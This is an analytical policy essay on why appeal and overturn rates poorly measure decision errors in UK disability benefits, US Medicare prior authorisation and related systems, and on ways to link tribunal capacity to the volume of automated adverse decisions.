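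The Fair Work Commission will soon have better data on AI use because, since 20 October 2026, it has required people to disclose any use of generative AI to write a document for a case. Its forms for individual disputes include a section for this. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance* (2026) notes that disclosure does not affect how the Commission judges a document's merits, so long as the person meets the requirements. This matters because the research found that applicants were more willing to be open if they thought it would not count against them. A benefits tribunal could add the same question to its appeal form, then compare how long appeals take and how often they succeed with and without disclosed AI use.

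## Who appeals and what overturned decisions show

Most people who receive an adverse decision never appeal to a tribunal. Public bodies and their critics still judge all decisions by the appeal rate and the overturn rate, which is the share of challenged decisions changed in the person's favour. Neither is an error rate, although people often treat one or the other that way.

### What 40 appeals can show

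Suppose an office makes 1,000 adverse decisions, people appeal against 40 of them, and the tribunal overturns 24. The appeal rate is 4% and the overturn rate is 60%. Even if the tribunal is always right, the office could have made anywhere from 24 to 984 mistakes, because nobody has checked the 960 decisions that people did not appeal.

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them appeal, and 24 of those win. The office's error rate is 2.4% if everyone who did not appeal got the right decision, and 60% if the other 960 decisions were wrong as often as the 40 that were appealed. The true rate is probably somewhere in between. People who feel wronged are more likely to appeal, so the 960 should contain a smaller share of mistakes, but some people with good cases give up or never understand why the office refused them.

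Only re-examining a random sample narrows the range. Suppose reviewers draw 100 of the 960, ask those claimants for evidence, decide the cases again and find 10 mistakes. That suggests about 96 mistakes among the 960, or between about 47 and 169 with the margin of error. With the 24 that the tribunal found, the total is about 120, so the tribunal found roughly one mistake in five.

| Assumption about the 960 | Wrong decisions out of 1,000 |
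|---|---|
| All were right | 24 |
| 10% were wrong, as in the random sample | About 120 |
| 60% were wrong, as among the 40 appeals | 600 |
| All were wrong | 984 |

Tribunals also make mistakes. Toth, in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules*, describes a university lecturer with autism and ADHD who relies on phone alarms and a smart speaker to cook safely and take her medication. The First-tier Tribunal decided that these were not disability aids because people without health conditions use them too. The Upper Tribunal ruled this an error of law and ordered a new hearing. If she had stopped after her first appeal, the refusal would have appeared in the statistics as a correct decision.

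A tribunal may also overturn a decision that was reasonable on the evidence the official had. Such a decision counts as a mistake only if the official should have asked for more evidence. In Ruth's case the office should have asked, because the tax record could not show when she had earned her holiday pay.

### Appeals over Personal Independence Payment

DWP's statistics to April 2026 cover 3.6 million initial PIP decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. For every 1,000 of these, claimants asked DWP to reconsider about 200, and DWP changed the award in about 30. Claimants lodged about 70 appeals. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour in about 13 of those before the hearing, and the tribunal overturned about 30 more. Some appeals are still undecided, so the number overturned will rise.

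People appealed 7% of all decisions. This is not quite the appeal rate for adverse decisions, because 54% of all decisions were awards, which claimants can challenge only as too low. Even if every appeal had come from someone whom DWP had refused outright, about 85% of refusals would have gone unappealed.

The tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions it heard. Claimants gained something in nearly three in four of the appeals that ended in a DWP concession or a hearing. A department can change the published overturn rate by conceding more or fewer strong cases before they are heard. DWP conceded 37% of appeals against initial decisions made in 2020–21 and 17% of appeals against those made in 2024–25.

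DWP also reviews existing awards. Claimants appealed only 4% of these reviews, but the tribunal overturned the decision in 80% of the appeals it heard. The low appeal rate is less worrying given that nearly four in five planned reviews leave the award unchanged or increase it.

### Mandatory reconsideration

Since 2013 most benefit claimants have had to ask DWP for a mandatory reconsideration before they can appeal. Rizzotti and Tomlinson conclude that this extra stage reduces the number of cases that reach the tribunal. In early 2026 the benefit tribunal's backlog was growing but was still about half its 2013 peak.

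Reconsideration can reduce appeals by correcting mistakes or by wearing people down. For every 100 completed reconsiderations of an initial PIP decision, DWP changes 16 awards and claimants lodge 34 appeals. Even if all 34 appeals came from the 84 people whose awards did not change, 50 of those people (60%) did not appeal, more than three times the number whose awards changed. Some may have read DWP's reasons and accepted that they did not qualify, while others may have had a good case but no energy left to pursue it. DWP's figures do not separate the two groups, so a fall in appeals is poor evidence that reconsideration works.

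The outcome of a reconsideration depends heavily on how thoroughly the reviewer examines the case. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during the reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% that January to 39% in December. The original decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse within a year. In the quarter to April 2026 the share was 26%. These percentages are higher than the 16% for initial decisions partly because they include claims that DWP refused before any assessment, for example because a form arrived late.

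The tribunal's statistics also leave out people waiting for a reconsideration. In October 2026 DWP had 88,500 universal credit reconsiderations outstanding and 71,000 for PIP, according to a minister's answer to UK Parliament. Most of these claimants cannot appeal until DWP replies. The typical PIP reconsideration took about six weeks in April 2026, roughly half as long as three months earlier.

Claimants normally need DWP's notice of the reconsideration result to start an appeal, which gives the department some control over who reaches the tribunal. It has repeatedly lost in court over how it used that control. In 2017 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the restrictions on appeals by people who had asked for reconsideration late were unlawful, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017). One of the chambers' barristers worked on the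 case, which the charity Child Poverty Action Group brought.

A later dispute concerned what counts as a reconsideration. Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains that a claimant starts a dispute by asking DWP to revise a decision, which means correcting it from the date it took effect. DWP can also supersede a decision, which changes the award only from a later date. In the Upper Tribunal's *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), a man objected to how DWP had treated his housing costs when it superseded his universal credit award. DWP declined to issue a reconsideration notice, saying that a "policy issue" was involved. The First-tier Tribunal then struck out his appeal, reasoning that it had no jurisdiction without the notice. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that DWP's conduct could only mean that it had considered whether to revise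 the decision.

In September 2026 the Upper Tribunal ruled against DWP again in *Dawod*, and stopped it from blocking appeals by saying that no reconsideration had taken place. A claimant whose request DWP has in effect refused now has a strong argument for appealing without a reconsideration notice. But many people would have believed a letter telling them they had nothing to appeal, and overturn rates do not include them.

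### Medicare Advantage

In 2024, about 33 million Americans had Medicare cover through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. Nearly all these plans require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve certain treatments before a patient receives them. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, about 380,000, or 9% of all refusals.

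These appeals are internal reconsiderations, so the insurers were changing their own decisions. KFF says a reversal could mean the insurer should have approved the request at the start, or that the doctor later supplied a missing document. The patient waits in either case, but the way to prevent missing documents is to improve the request form rather than the review.

A high overturn rate can be a sign of careful review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, unlike in the other two markets, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has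 suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine their refusals closely when a patient first appeals, which may help to explain the higher rate. The 67% does not show that the rate fell from 80.7%, because the 2025 figures cover only standard requests to the largest insurers and KFF weighted them by enrolment.

Insurers must publish only percentages. One that reports reversing 0% of appealed refusals need not disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

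Appeal rates are also a poor guide to where the mistakes are. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, required prior authorisation for only a few services in 2022. Patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and won 63.9% of those appeals. An official who used appeal rates to decide what to investigate would start with ambulances, although the equipment refusals seem to need a random check at least as much.

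| Programme | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned | Share of all decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, initial decisions, 2021–2025 | 7% | 65% at hearings | 3% at hearings |
| PIP, award reviews, 2021–2025 | 4% | 80% at hearings | 1% at hearings |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% by the insurer | 9% |
| Traditional Medicare refusals, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% at the first level | 2% |

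The PIP rows count every decision, including awards, while the Medicare rows count only refusals.

### The WISeR trial

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial in six states that extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare to 13 more kinds of treatment. Under the trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six technology companies use AI to help check requests, and a clinician must make the final decision on any refusal.

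The companies earn money from spending that their refusals prevent. CMS does not pay them for refusals that are later overturned. It also argues that they have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of every resubmission. These incentives depend on people challenging wrong refusals, because the company keeps its payment if nobody does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%.

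Few formal appeals are likely under WISeR. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor can appeal only after treating the patient and submitting the claim. The doctor must therefore first provide a treatment that Medicare has already indicated it will not pay for, so the appeal rate will partly measure how much financial risk doctors are willing to take. Doctors can instead resubmit the request as often as they like.

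CMS has not yet published full results. In June 2026 members of Congress complained about the lack of comprehensive data and asked CMS for appeal rates, in a letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Records that EFF obtained show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS wanted requests answered within 72 hours, but one took 83 days. By the end of those three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

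The first study of the trial, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), measured treatment rather than refusals. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the first half of 2026, and the other listed treatments fell by 19.5%. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, so the new requirement probably caused the declines. The gap for injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps as clinics got used to the paperwork, while the gap for the other treatments hardly changed.

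Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals cannot be used to tell either, because some of these patients probably never made a request that anyone could refuse.

### Why people do not appeal

Some people do not know that they can appeal, including many American patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). A notice like Ruth's makes appealing harder still, because even people who know they can appeal need to see what went wrong.

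Others know they can appeal but cannot face the work. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, drove ten hours to get one back injection under WISeR. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill in a form, and he has not gone. Doctors in Washington State told Fu that challenging a refusal can take weeks (*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). Persistence can work. Amy Smith, a cancer patient whose private insurer had refused her a liver transplant several times, won approval after a company used AI to help write her appeal.

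Illness makes it harder for people claiming disability benefits to meet appeal deadlines. In the past five years, a psychiatric disorder was the main condition in 40% of PIP assessments. A person with severe depression has a month to ask for reconsideration and must then make a separate appeal to the tribunal. Someone with a partial award also risks losing money by appealing, because the tribunal considers the case afresh and can reduce the award.

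Waiting also harms people, even where an appeal is free. The Administrative Justice Council, which advises the British government and judges, asked for evidence about disadvantage in the system. Legal Futures' *Increased tribunal delays have “profound impact” on claimants* reports that respondents described worsening mental health among people waiting for tribunals, and some who dropped out. Because this evidence comes from people who chose to respond, it doesn't measure the extent of the problem. An office could measure it by re-deciding a random sample of the cases that people abandoned after reconsideration. If money and education predict who appeals, as Huq expects, the office would find more mistakes among poorer claimants than the tribunal does.

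### How agencies and critics use the rates

DWP lists among the main findings of its PIP statistics that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions, and gives the 65% overturn rate only in a later section. Campaigners prefer the rate at hearings, which The Independent recently put at 74% for PIP, and treat it as evidence of a serious problem with DWP's decisions. Child Poverty Action Group's *Computer says no* (2023) concludes directly from a 63% success rate in universal credit appeals that too many officials get decisions wrong the first time. The charity may well be right, but its other evidence about how the benefit works supports that conclusion better than the success rate does.

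The letter to CMS makes the same mistake more plainly. It cites an official finding that "75 percent of denied prior authorization requests" in Medicare Advantage "were overturned on appeal", and concludes that the refusals were often unfounded. A reader could easily take this to mean that insurers reversed three-quarters of all refusals, but the share in 2024 was 9%, according to KFF.

Overturn rates can still be useful for comparison. If the rate for one type of decision jumps while the appeal rate and the reviewers' methods stay the same, something has probably changed in the original decisions. A very high rate, like the 95.5% that KFF found for the insurer Centene in 2024, justifies checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

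The reasons for overturning decisions are usually more informative than the overturn rate. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt concerned a few people, but they identified a fault in the method used to calculate hundreds of thousands of debts. Officials did not need to estimate the error rate to act on those rulings. The British government's current review of PIP proposes "learning" from reconsiderations and appeals to make decisions more consistent. To do that, DWP would have to record why each decision changed and distinguish cases where the claimant produced a new medical report from those where the official had misread the old one.

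## Ways to tie appeal capacity to decision volume

An office that learns from its lost appeals still has little reason to consider how many more appeals the tribunal can hear. Governments can give it a reason by limiting how many notices it can issue or by making it pay for delays and mistakes. They can also try to increase the number of appeals that tribunals decide. Several of these methods already exist in law, though mostly in forms that weren't designed for automated decisions.

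| Option | Who bears the cost | What exists at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on adverse notices | The department, through later savings | A proposal; Britain once capped one type of notice without linking it to appeals |
| Staged release with a stop rule | The department | A partial version for Medicare's auditors |
| Payment until the appeal is decided | The department, and appellants who lose and must repay | Law in the United States, Germany and, for one benefit, Britain |
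| Automatic result after a missed deadline | The department if the claim succeeds, the claimant if it fails | Law in both forms |
| Correction for everyone affected | The department | Done after large errors, usually late |
| Charge for lost appeals | The department | A British proposal; related charges in the United States and Germany |
| More judges or simpler procedure | The justice budget, and appellants if hearings become less thorough | Recruitment under way; German and British bills pending |
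| AI help for judges | The justice budget | In use in British immigration tribunals |

### A cap on adverse notices

The backlog formula can be rearranged to give a limit on the number of adverse decisions an office can notify in a year, which is appeal capacity divided by the appeal rate. If a tribunal can decide 2,100 appeals a year and people challenge 4% of notices, the office can send 52,500 notices a year, or about 1,000 a week. To send 10,000 more, the office would first have to pay for 400 more hearings.

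Any existing backlog lowers the limit. If 1,000 people are already waiting and the tribunal plans to hear their cases within two years, it needs 500 hearings a year for them, and the limit falls to 40,000. An office with a backlog of 17,900 would have to send no notices for eight and a half years, so a cap is useful mainly before a system starts.

The office also has to estimate the appeal rate. If 40 people appeal against the first 1,000 notices, the true rate is probably between 3% and 5.4%, which puts the limit between about 39,000 and 71,000 notices. A careful office would start at the lower figure. A reliable count of appeals would also take some months, because in Britain reconsideration comes before appeal.

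Britain has capped notices by law, though for a different reason. Under regulations made in 2019, once 10,000 people moved from older benefits had received Universal Credit awards, DWP had to stop sending notices and tell Parliament. The pandemic halted the pilot long before it reached the limit, and the government removed the limit through new regulations in 2022. This suggests that governments can easily add such a cap to the law and later remove it.

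A cap delays lawful decisions as well as wrong ones. While the office holds back a refusal, the applicant has no money and nothing to appeal against. In June 2026, 40,168 people in Britain were waiting for a first asylum decision and 90,341 for the outcome of an appeal, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office to drop five-day notice before deporting failed asylum seekers*. A cap on refusals would have moved some people from the second queue to the first without shortening anyone's wait. This delay is a good reason not to cap refusals of new applications. It is a much weaker reason not to cap the number of debts, cuts and reviews of existing awards, because the office chooses when to act on those and the person keeps the benefit in the meantime.

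The formula also rewards an office for discouraging appeals. If its letters are so confusing that the appeal rate drops from 4% to 2%, its limit doubles to 105,000. Someone outside the office should therefore set the rate, and lower it only if a random sample of unappealed decisions shows that mistakes have become rarer.

### Staged release with a stop rule

An office could release a system in stages of, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 decisions instead of setting one limit for the year, and the system could stop automatically if too many decisions turn out to be wrong. In the Australian job-seeker case, the department took about ten months to pause the cancellations after lawyers spotted the fault, which is an argument for making the stop automatic.

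The overturn rate is hard to use as a trigger, however. At a 4% appeal rate, the first 500 notices would produce 20 appeals. If 12 succeeded, the overturn rate would be 60%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be from 39% to 78%. The results would also arrive late, since British benefit appeals take 37 weeks on average. The count of overturned decisions must also include cases that the department concedes before the hearing.

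A random sample works faster. Reviewers could decide 300 of the first 500 cases again before the office sent any letters. If they found 15 mistakes, or 5%, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, which is enough to justify stopping a system that has to stay under 2%. Appeals could then serve as a second check for mistakes the reviewers missed because the file itself was wrong.

Medicare adopted something close to a stop rule after its hearing backlog grew. It told its recovery auditors to keep their overturn rate at the first level of appeal below 10%. If an auditor exceeded that rate, Medicare could reduce the number of records it was allowed to request or halt some kinds of review. The rule excluded findings overturned because the hospital had initially sent too little paperwork. This is reasonable, but it gives auditors a reason to blame missing paperwork when their findings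 are overturned. Appeals from recovery audits almost disappeared in the following years, but Medicare had also narrowed what the auditors could check and settled many old disputes, so nobody can say how much the rule contributed.

The trigger for a stop rule should be based on the error rate of the officials the program replaces, measured by the same test before launch. This answers the objection departments will raise, that a few unlucky cases could halt a program that is still more accurate than those officials. If officials wrongly refuse 6% of claimants, a program that wrongly refuses 5% should keep running while its designers work to reduce its errors.

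### Payment until the appeal is decided

If a person keeps receiving a benefit until the tribunal decides, a slow tribunal costs the department money. Suppose a benefit is worth £100 a week and an appeal takes 37 weeks, so each appellant receives £3,700 while waiting. If 60% of 2,000 appellants win, those 1,200 were owed the money anyway, but the other 800 will have received nearly £3 million in total that they were not entitled to. If the wait grew to eight and a half years, each appellant would receive about £44,000, and the department would have a strong interest in paying for more judges.

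Under American law, payments of several benefits can already continue until a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments to someone in need. In 1976 the Court rejected a similar argument by George Eldridge over disability benefit, but Congress later let people whose benefit ends on medical grounds ask for payments to continue until an administrative law judge decides. If they lose, they normally have to repay the money unless the agency waives the debt.

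In Germany, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an order that takes something away. A statute can exclude this protection, as it does for cuts to basic income support for jobseekers, and an agency can also declare its own order immediately enforceable. The person must then ask a court to restore the suspension. Courts dealt with 48,213 applications of this general kind in 2024, according to the federal government's bill to reform the administrative courts, *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (2026). From that figure the government guesses, on rough assumptions, that agencies declare about 240,000 orders immediately enforceable each year, which would make the exception routine.

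The German bill would write into law the temporary orders, known as *Hängebeschlüsse*, that judges already use to preserve the status quo until they can consider an urgent application. It would also let agencies give their reasons for immediate enforcement by simple electronic means. Since software can write such reasons with no effort, the second change could easily outweigh the first.

In Britain, DWP pays a basic rate of Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people too ill to work, to claimants who are appealing to the tribunal against a finding that they are fit for work. It does not pay them during mandatory reconsideration, the internal review that comes before an appeal. In 2020, in a case brought by Michael Connor, the High Court ruled that DWP could not lawfully make these claimants go through reconsideration first, because the unpaid wait obstructed their access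 to the tribunal. Withholding payment until the appeal starts gives the department a reason to prolong reconsideration.

Some people would appeal just to keep the money, as critics fear. Making people repay if they lose discourages that, but it also frightens people with good cases, who can't be sure they will win. A compromise would be to reclaim the money only from people who gave false information. Departments can also avoid the arrangement by granting short awards, since there is nothing to continue once an award has expired. The arrangement also wouldn't help Ruth, because she never received the housing supplement and the office would have no payment to continue.

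### When a deadline passes

A law can also specify what happens if an office does not answer in time. Under Australia's NDIS changes of August 2026, a participant's request to have their plan reassessed because their circumstances have changed is treated as refused if the agency has not decided after 90 days. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that participants can then seek a review and need not keep applying.

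Treating an overdue request as refused is better than silence, which often leaves people with nothing to challenge. But the refusal comes without reasons, because nobody has considered the request, so the reviewer has to do the agency's work from the beginning. If the agency fell behind on 10,000 requests, it would automatically refuse them all, and only people who challenged the refusal would get an answer. The rule doesn't penalize a slow agency, so the agency can let difficult requests lapse and concentrate on easy ones.

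Since 2013 German law has given public health insurers three weeks to decide on a request for treatment, or five if they need a medical opinion. If an insurer misses the deadline without giving an adequate reason, the request counts as approved. In 2016 the Federal Social Court read this as a right to the treatment itself, but in 2020 it held that patients could only claim back the cost of treatment they had already bought for themselves. The rule now does much less for patients who can't pay in advance than for those who can.

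Automatic approval can also give money to people who do not qualify, or allow something dangerous. Legislatures usually respond by excluding risky subjects and large sums from it. For a benefit, the office could be allowed to stop future payments under an automatic award after reviewing the claim, while the claimant keeps the money already paid.

The larger problem with automatic approval is that an office could meet any deadline by having software refuse every undecided claim on the last permitted day. A careless office might well prefer that to paying by default. Automatic approval would therefore do more good at the reconsideration stage, if the law also required a person to consider the evidence there. A department that couldn't staff its reconsiderations would then have to pay the claimants or refuse fewer people.

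A deadline with no consequence for missing it mostly changes the order in which appeals are heard. Britain's Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 sets time limits for appeals by asylum seekers who receive accommodation support. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Senior President of Tribunals' Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a pilot to help the immigration tribunal meet them. Unless the tribunal gains judges, it can meet the limits only by making other appellants wait longer.

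### Correcting everyone affected

When one ruling exposes a fault in a rule that a program has applied to thousands of people, the office could correct all their cases without waiting for them to appeal. The tribunal would hear one case instead of hundreds, and people who never appealed would get the money they were owed.

DWP did this on a large scale for ESA. From 2011 it moved people onto ESA from older sickness benefits, often without checking whether they also qualified for an extra, income-related amount. It eventually re-examined about 600,000 cases. By 2021 it had paid some 118,000 people more than £600 million in arrears, or roughly £5,000 each. Very few of them would have got this money by appealing, since most did not know about the mistake.

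The department had first planned to pay arrears only from October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue. It relied on section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, which generally stops a test case from increasing other people's entitlement for the time before the ruling. Child Poverty Action Group took the department to court, and in July 2018 the government agreed to pay from the date each person had moved to ESA. Section 27 is still law, so the same Act that allows computers to make millions of benefit decisions also limits what a department owes when one of its rules turns out to be wrong.

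The government defends section 27 on the grounds that public finances need some certainty and that nobody can budget for a ruling that reopens 20 years of payments. That concern is fair when a court gives an unclear provision a meaning few people expected, but it is a weak justification when programmers misread a clear provision, as they did in Ruth's case. A legislature could keep the limit for errors where the law was unclear and remove it where the law was clear, although departments would then have a reason to argue that the law was unclear.

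Departments can also avoid a ruling by conceding the case. Australia's welfare agency reduced Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt to zero before a judge could decide on it, and so kept the scheme going for longer. A rule that requires correction only after a judgment would encourage more such concessions. The duty to correct should also apply when a department concedes a case because of a fault that affects other cases, and an ombudsman or auditor should be able to check the department's stated reason for conceding.

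### Charging the department

When a department wrongly refuses people, it saves money while the justice ministry pays for their appeals. In 2011 the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, an official advisory body that the British government later abolished, proposed a "polluter pays" approach, in which departments would contribute to the cost of tribunals according to the number of appeals they lost. The government did not adopt the idea as a general rule.

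At the British average of £1,091 per tribunal case, if an office's 500,000 notices a year led to 20,000 appeals, those appeals would cost about £22 million. If the office lost 60% of them and paid only for those cases, it would contribute £13 million. To cover the full cost, it would have to pay about £44 for every notice it sent. A charge per notice makes the tribunal's budget grow with the volume of decisions, while a charge per defeat gives the office a financial reason to decide accurately.

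Losing appeals does not seem to be enough to change how public bodies decide. Families almost always win at least part of what they want in appeals about special educational needs, yet English councils have kept refusing around 30% of requests, according to Rizzotti and Tomlinson. The councils pay their own legal costs but not the tribunal's. The Department for Education's current proposals are intended to keep cases from reaching the tribunal and to change what it can order in those that do.

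Some American evidence suggests that a weak charge achieves little. Medicare's recovery auditors had to hand back their fee if any level of appeal overturned a finding, yet appeals to judges grew tenfold. An auditor who earned $100 on each of 100 findings and lost ten of them on appeal still kept $9,000. To discourage doubtful findings, a charge has to exceed what the office gained from the decision.

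In Germany's social courts, public health insurers pay a flat fee of €150 for each first-instance case, whether they win or lose. This ties some of the courts' income to the number of disputes, but the fee is small compared with the cost of many treatments.

Treasury officials would object that a charge only moves money within government, and that the department might receive a larger budget next year. Germany's bill addresses this objection for a related problem, agencies that ignore court orders. It would raise the maximum fine from €10,000 to €25,000 and send the money to a different public authority or a charity, as Haufe's *Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung wird grundlegend modernisiert* (2026) explains. Courts could also make the fine due every day, week or month until the agency complied. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, called it unreasonable to allow this from the first warning,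 according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigung verwaltungsgerichtlicher Verfahren* (2026). The government expects little expense, because courts very rarely have to enforce rulings against public bodies.

A charge for losing might also make a department concede good and bad appeals alike. That drawback would be modest if the charge were close to the price of a hearing, since the department would still save money by contesting appeals it expected to win. Clause 10 of the UK Parliament's pending *Immigration and Asylum Bill* is narrower than a charge for losing. It concerns charges for wasted resources, which would penalise the way someone conducts a case, not an unlawful refusal.

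Governments find it easier to charge people who appeal than to expand appeal capacity. In November 2026 Germany's state and federal justice ministers discussed charging people €15 towards urgent cases in the social courts, to curb a surge in applications written with AI. The welfare association VdK replied that access to the law must not depend on money and that the courts need more staff and better technology, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026). The fee would be hardest on people whose benefits have stopped, for whom €15 is several days' food.

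Britain introduced much higher fees in 2013, charging up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees did not mainly deter weak claims. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

### More judges, smaller panels and new adjudicators

Adding judges is the most direct remedy, and the extra Medicare judges helped to clear that backlog. But recruitment takes time and depends on finding suitable people. A British recruitment round for 94 salaried tribunal judges in 2024–25 produced only 72 recommended candidates, though a separate round for 150 part-time judges found 166 who were suitable. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also reports a shortage of legal officers, so judges have to spend time on work that officers would otherwise do. Recruiting those officers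 may be a cheaper way to add hearings.

Germany wants to use its existing judges differently. Its administrative court cases last about 14 months on average, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026). Under the September bill, panels in the higher administrative courts could hand many more cases to a single member if the cases are neither especially difficult nor of fundamental importance. Judges on probation in the lower courts could sit alone after six months instead of a year.

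Replacing a three-judge panel with a single judge saves less than two-thirds of the judges' time, because one panel member usually does most of the preparation. If that judge spends ten hours on a case and the other two spend two hours each, deciding alone reduces the total from 14 hours to ten, so the court could decide 40% more cases of that type.

The German federal government acknowledges in its notes that decisions by several judges lead to deeper argument and help the courts assure quality. It still expects no loss from letting newer judges decide alone, reasoning that they will get only suitable cases and that courts will prepare them first. It also points out that the six-month rule already applies to asylum cases, where a mistake can be fatal, but this shows only that the law allows such a rule. The government plans no separate evaluation, saying that it follows developments in court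 procedure anyway.

Simple cases are harder to identify than the bill implies. Ruth's case looks very simple on paper because her recorded income is above the limit. Courts could check their choices with little extra work by sending a random share of the "simple" cases to a full panel and comparing the results. The higher courts can choose whether to use single judges, so researchers could also compare courts that use them often with courts that rarely do.

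The same bill would make it easier to object to a decision by allowing objections by ordinary e-mail wherever the authority accepts it. The government estimates that at least 800,000 objections a year would arrive this way, saving each sender 54 seconds and €3.50 in postage. The estimate does not include people who would object only because it had become easier, and e-mail is also the easiest form of objection for a chatbot to produce. The experts at a public hearing on 14 October broadly welcomed the bill's aim, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Reform der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung* (2026). Most of the bill is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if parliament passes it.

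Britain plans to move immigration appeals from the tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The House of Commons passed the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would create the authority, by 290 votes to 94 in November 2026. The government expects to appoint the authority's chair by spring 2027, according to Business Standard's *UK passes Immigration Bill*. The International Bar Association's *Immigration* describes the authority as a body within the Home Office, the department whose refusals it would judge, and reports that it is meant to reduce the backlog.

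The authority would decide appeals about refugee protection, human rights and the rights of EU citizens who settled before Brexit. Berry (2026), in *The proposed ‘Independent Immigration Appeals Authority’*, argues that legally qualified people should continue to decide them. The case for that is strong because an appeal in this field can depend on both a disputed account of torture and several layers of treaty, statute and rules. The case for using adjudicators instead of judges is that the government could recruit them from a larger pool, which matters because unfilled posts add no capacity to decide appeals.

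Amnesty UK warned that the bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny (Electronic Immigration Network, *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*). That slightly overstates the change, because clause 7 provides a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. But judges would become involved a stage later, and if adjudicators made more mistakes than judges, some of the backlog would move to the Upper Tribunal. Clause 9 also deals with speeding up cases at the Home Secretary's request, which would give one party to the appeals a say in the order in which they are heard.

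In *Stop blaming judges for the Home Office's asylum mistakes*, Mark Evans, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, would start with the quality of refusals. He points out that only 52% of the Home Office decisions checked in 2023–24 met its own quality standards. A decision can fail such a check and still reach the right result, so the other 48% were not necessarily wrong. Evans also expects strain while the old and new systems run side by side and compete for recruits. His remedy would reduce the number of appeals but do little for the 90,341 people already waiting.

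Evans complained that the bill did nothing to ensure access to legal help, which 63% of people in England and Wales lack locally for immigration cases. The version that went to the House of Lords has a clause on making advice and representation before the authority more available. If that clause brings in enough lawyers, it could save more hearing time than changing the decision-maker, because prepared appellants are less likely to need adjournments.

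### AI help for tribunals

Immigration tribunal judges in Britain are already approved to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that their training encourages them to use it to index and summarise the evidence, build a timeline, list the disputed issues and fill in a decision template. They can also use it to check a draft decision for omissions against summaries of the evidence and arguments. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The courts service describes the tool more narrowly, as focused on transcribing decisions that judges dictate.

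The tribunals are also exploring AI to transcribe hearings and enter the details of new appeals, which would free legal officers for other work. These uses are easier to defend than summaries because someone can check a transcript against the recording and the entered details against the original.

If an appeal takes a judge ten hours, including four spent reading the papers and writing the decision, software that halved those four hours would let the same judges decide 25% more appeals. They would still spend as long listening to each appellant. A 25% increase would have been enough to stop the benefit and special-needs backlogs growing in the four years to 2024–25, but not the immigration backlog.

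Barristers and AI experts have warned that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring, according to Eastern Eye. The ban on analysis does not fully address this concern, because choosing the disputed issues is itself analysis. If the list omits a point that an appellant made badly in broken English, the judge may never look for it. Checking the draft against summaries has the same weakness, because the check will miss any fact the summary omits and the tool will report that the decision is complete.

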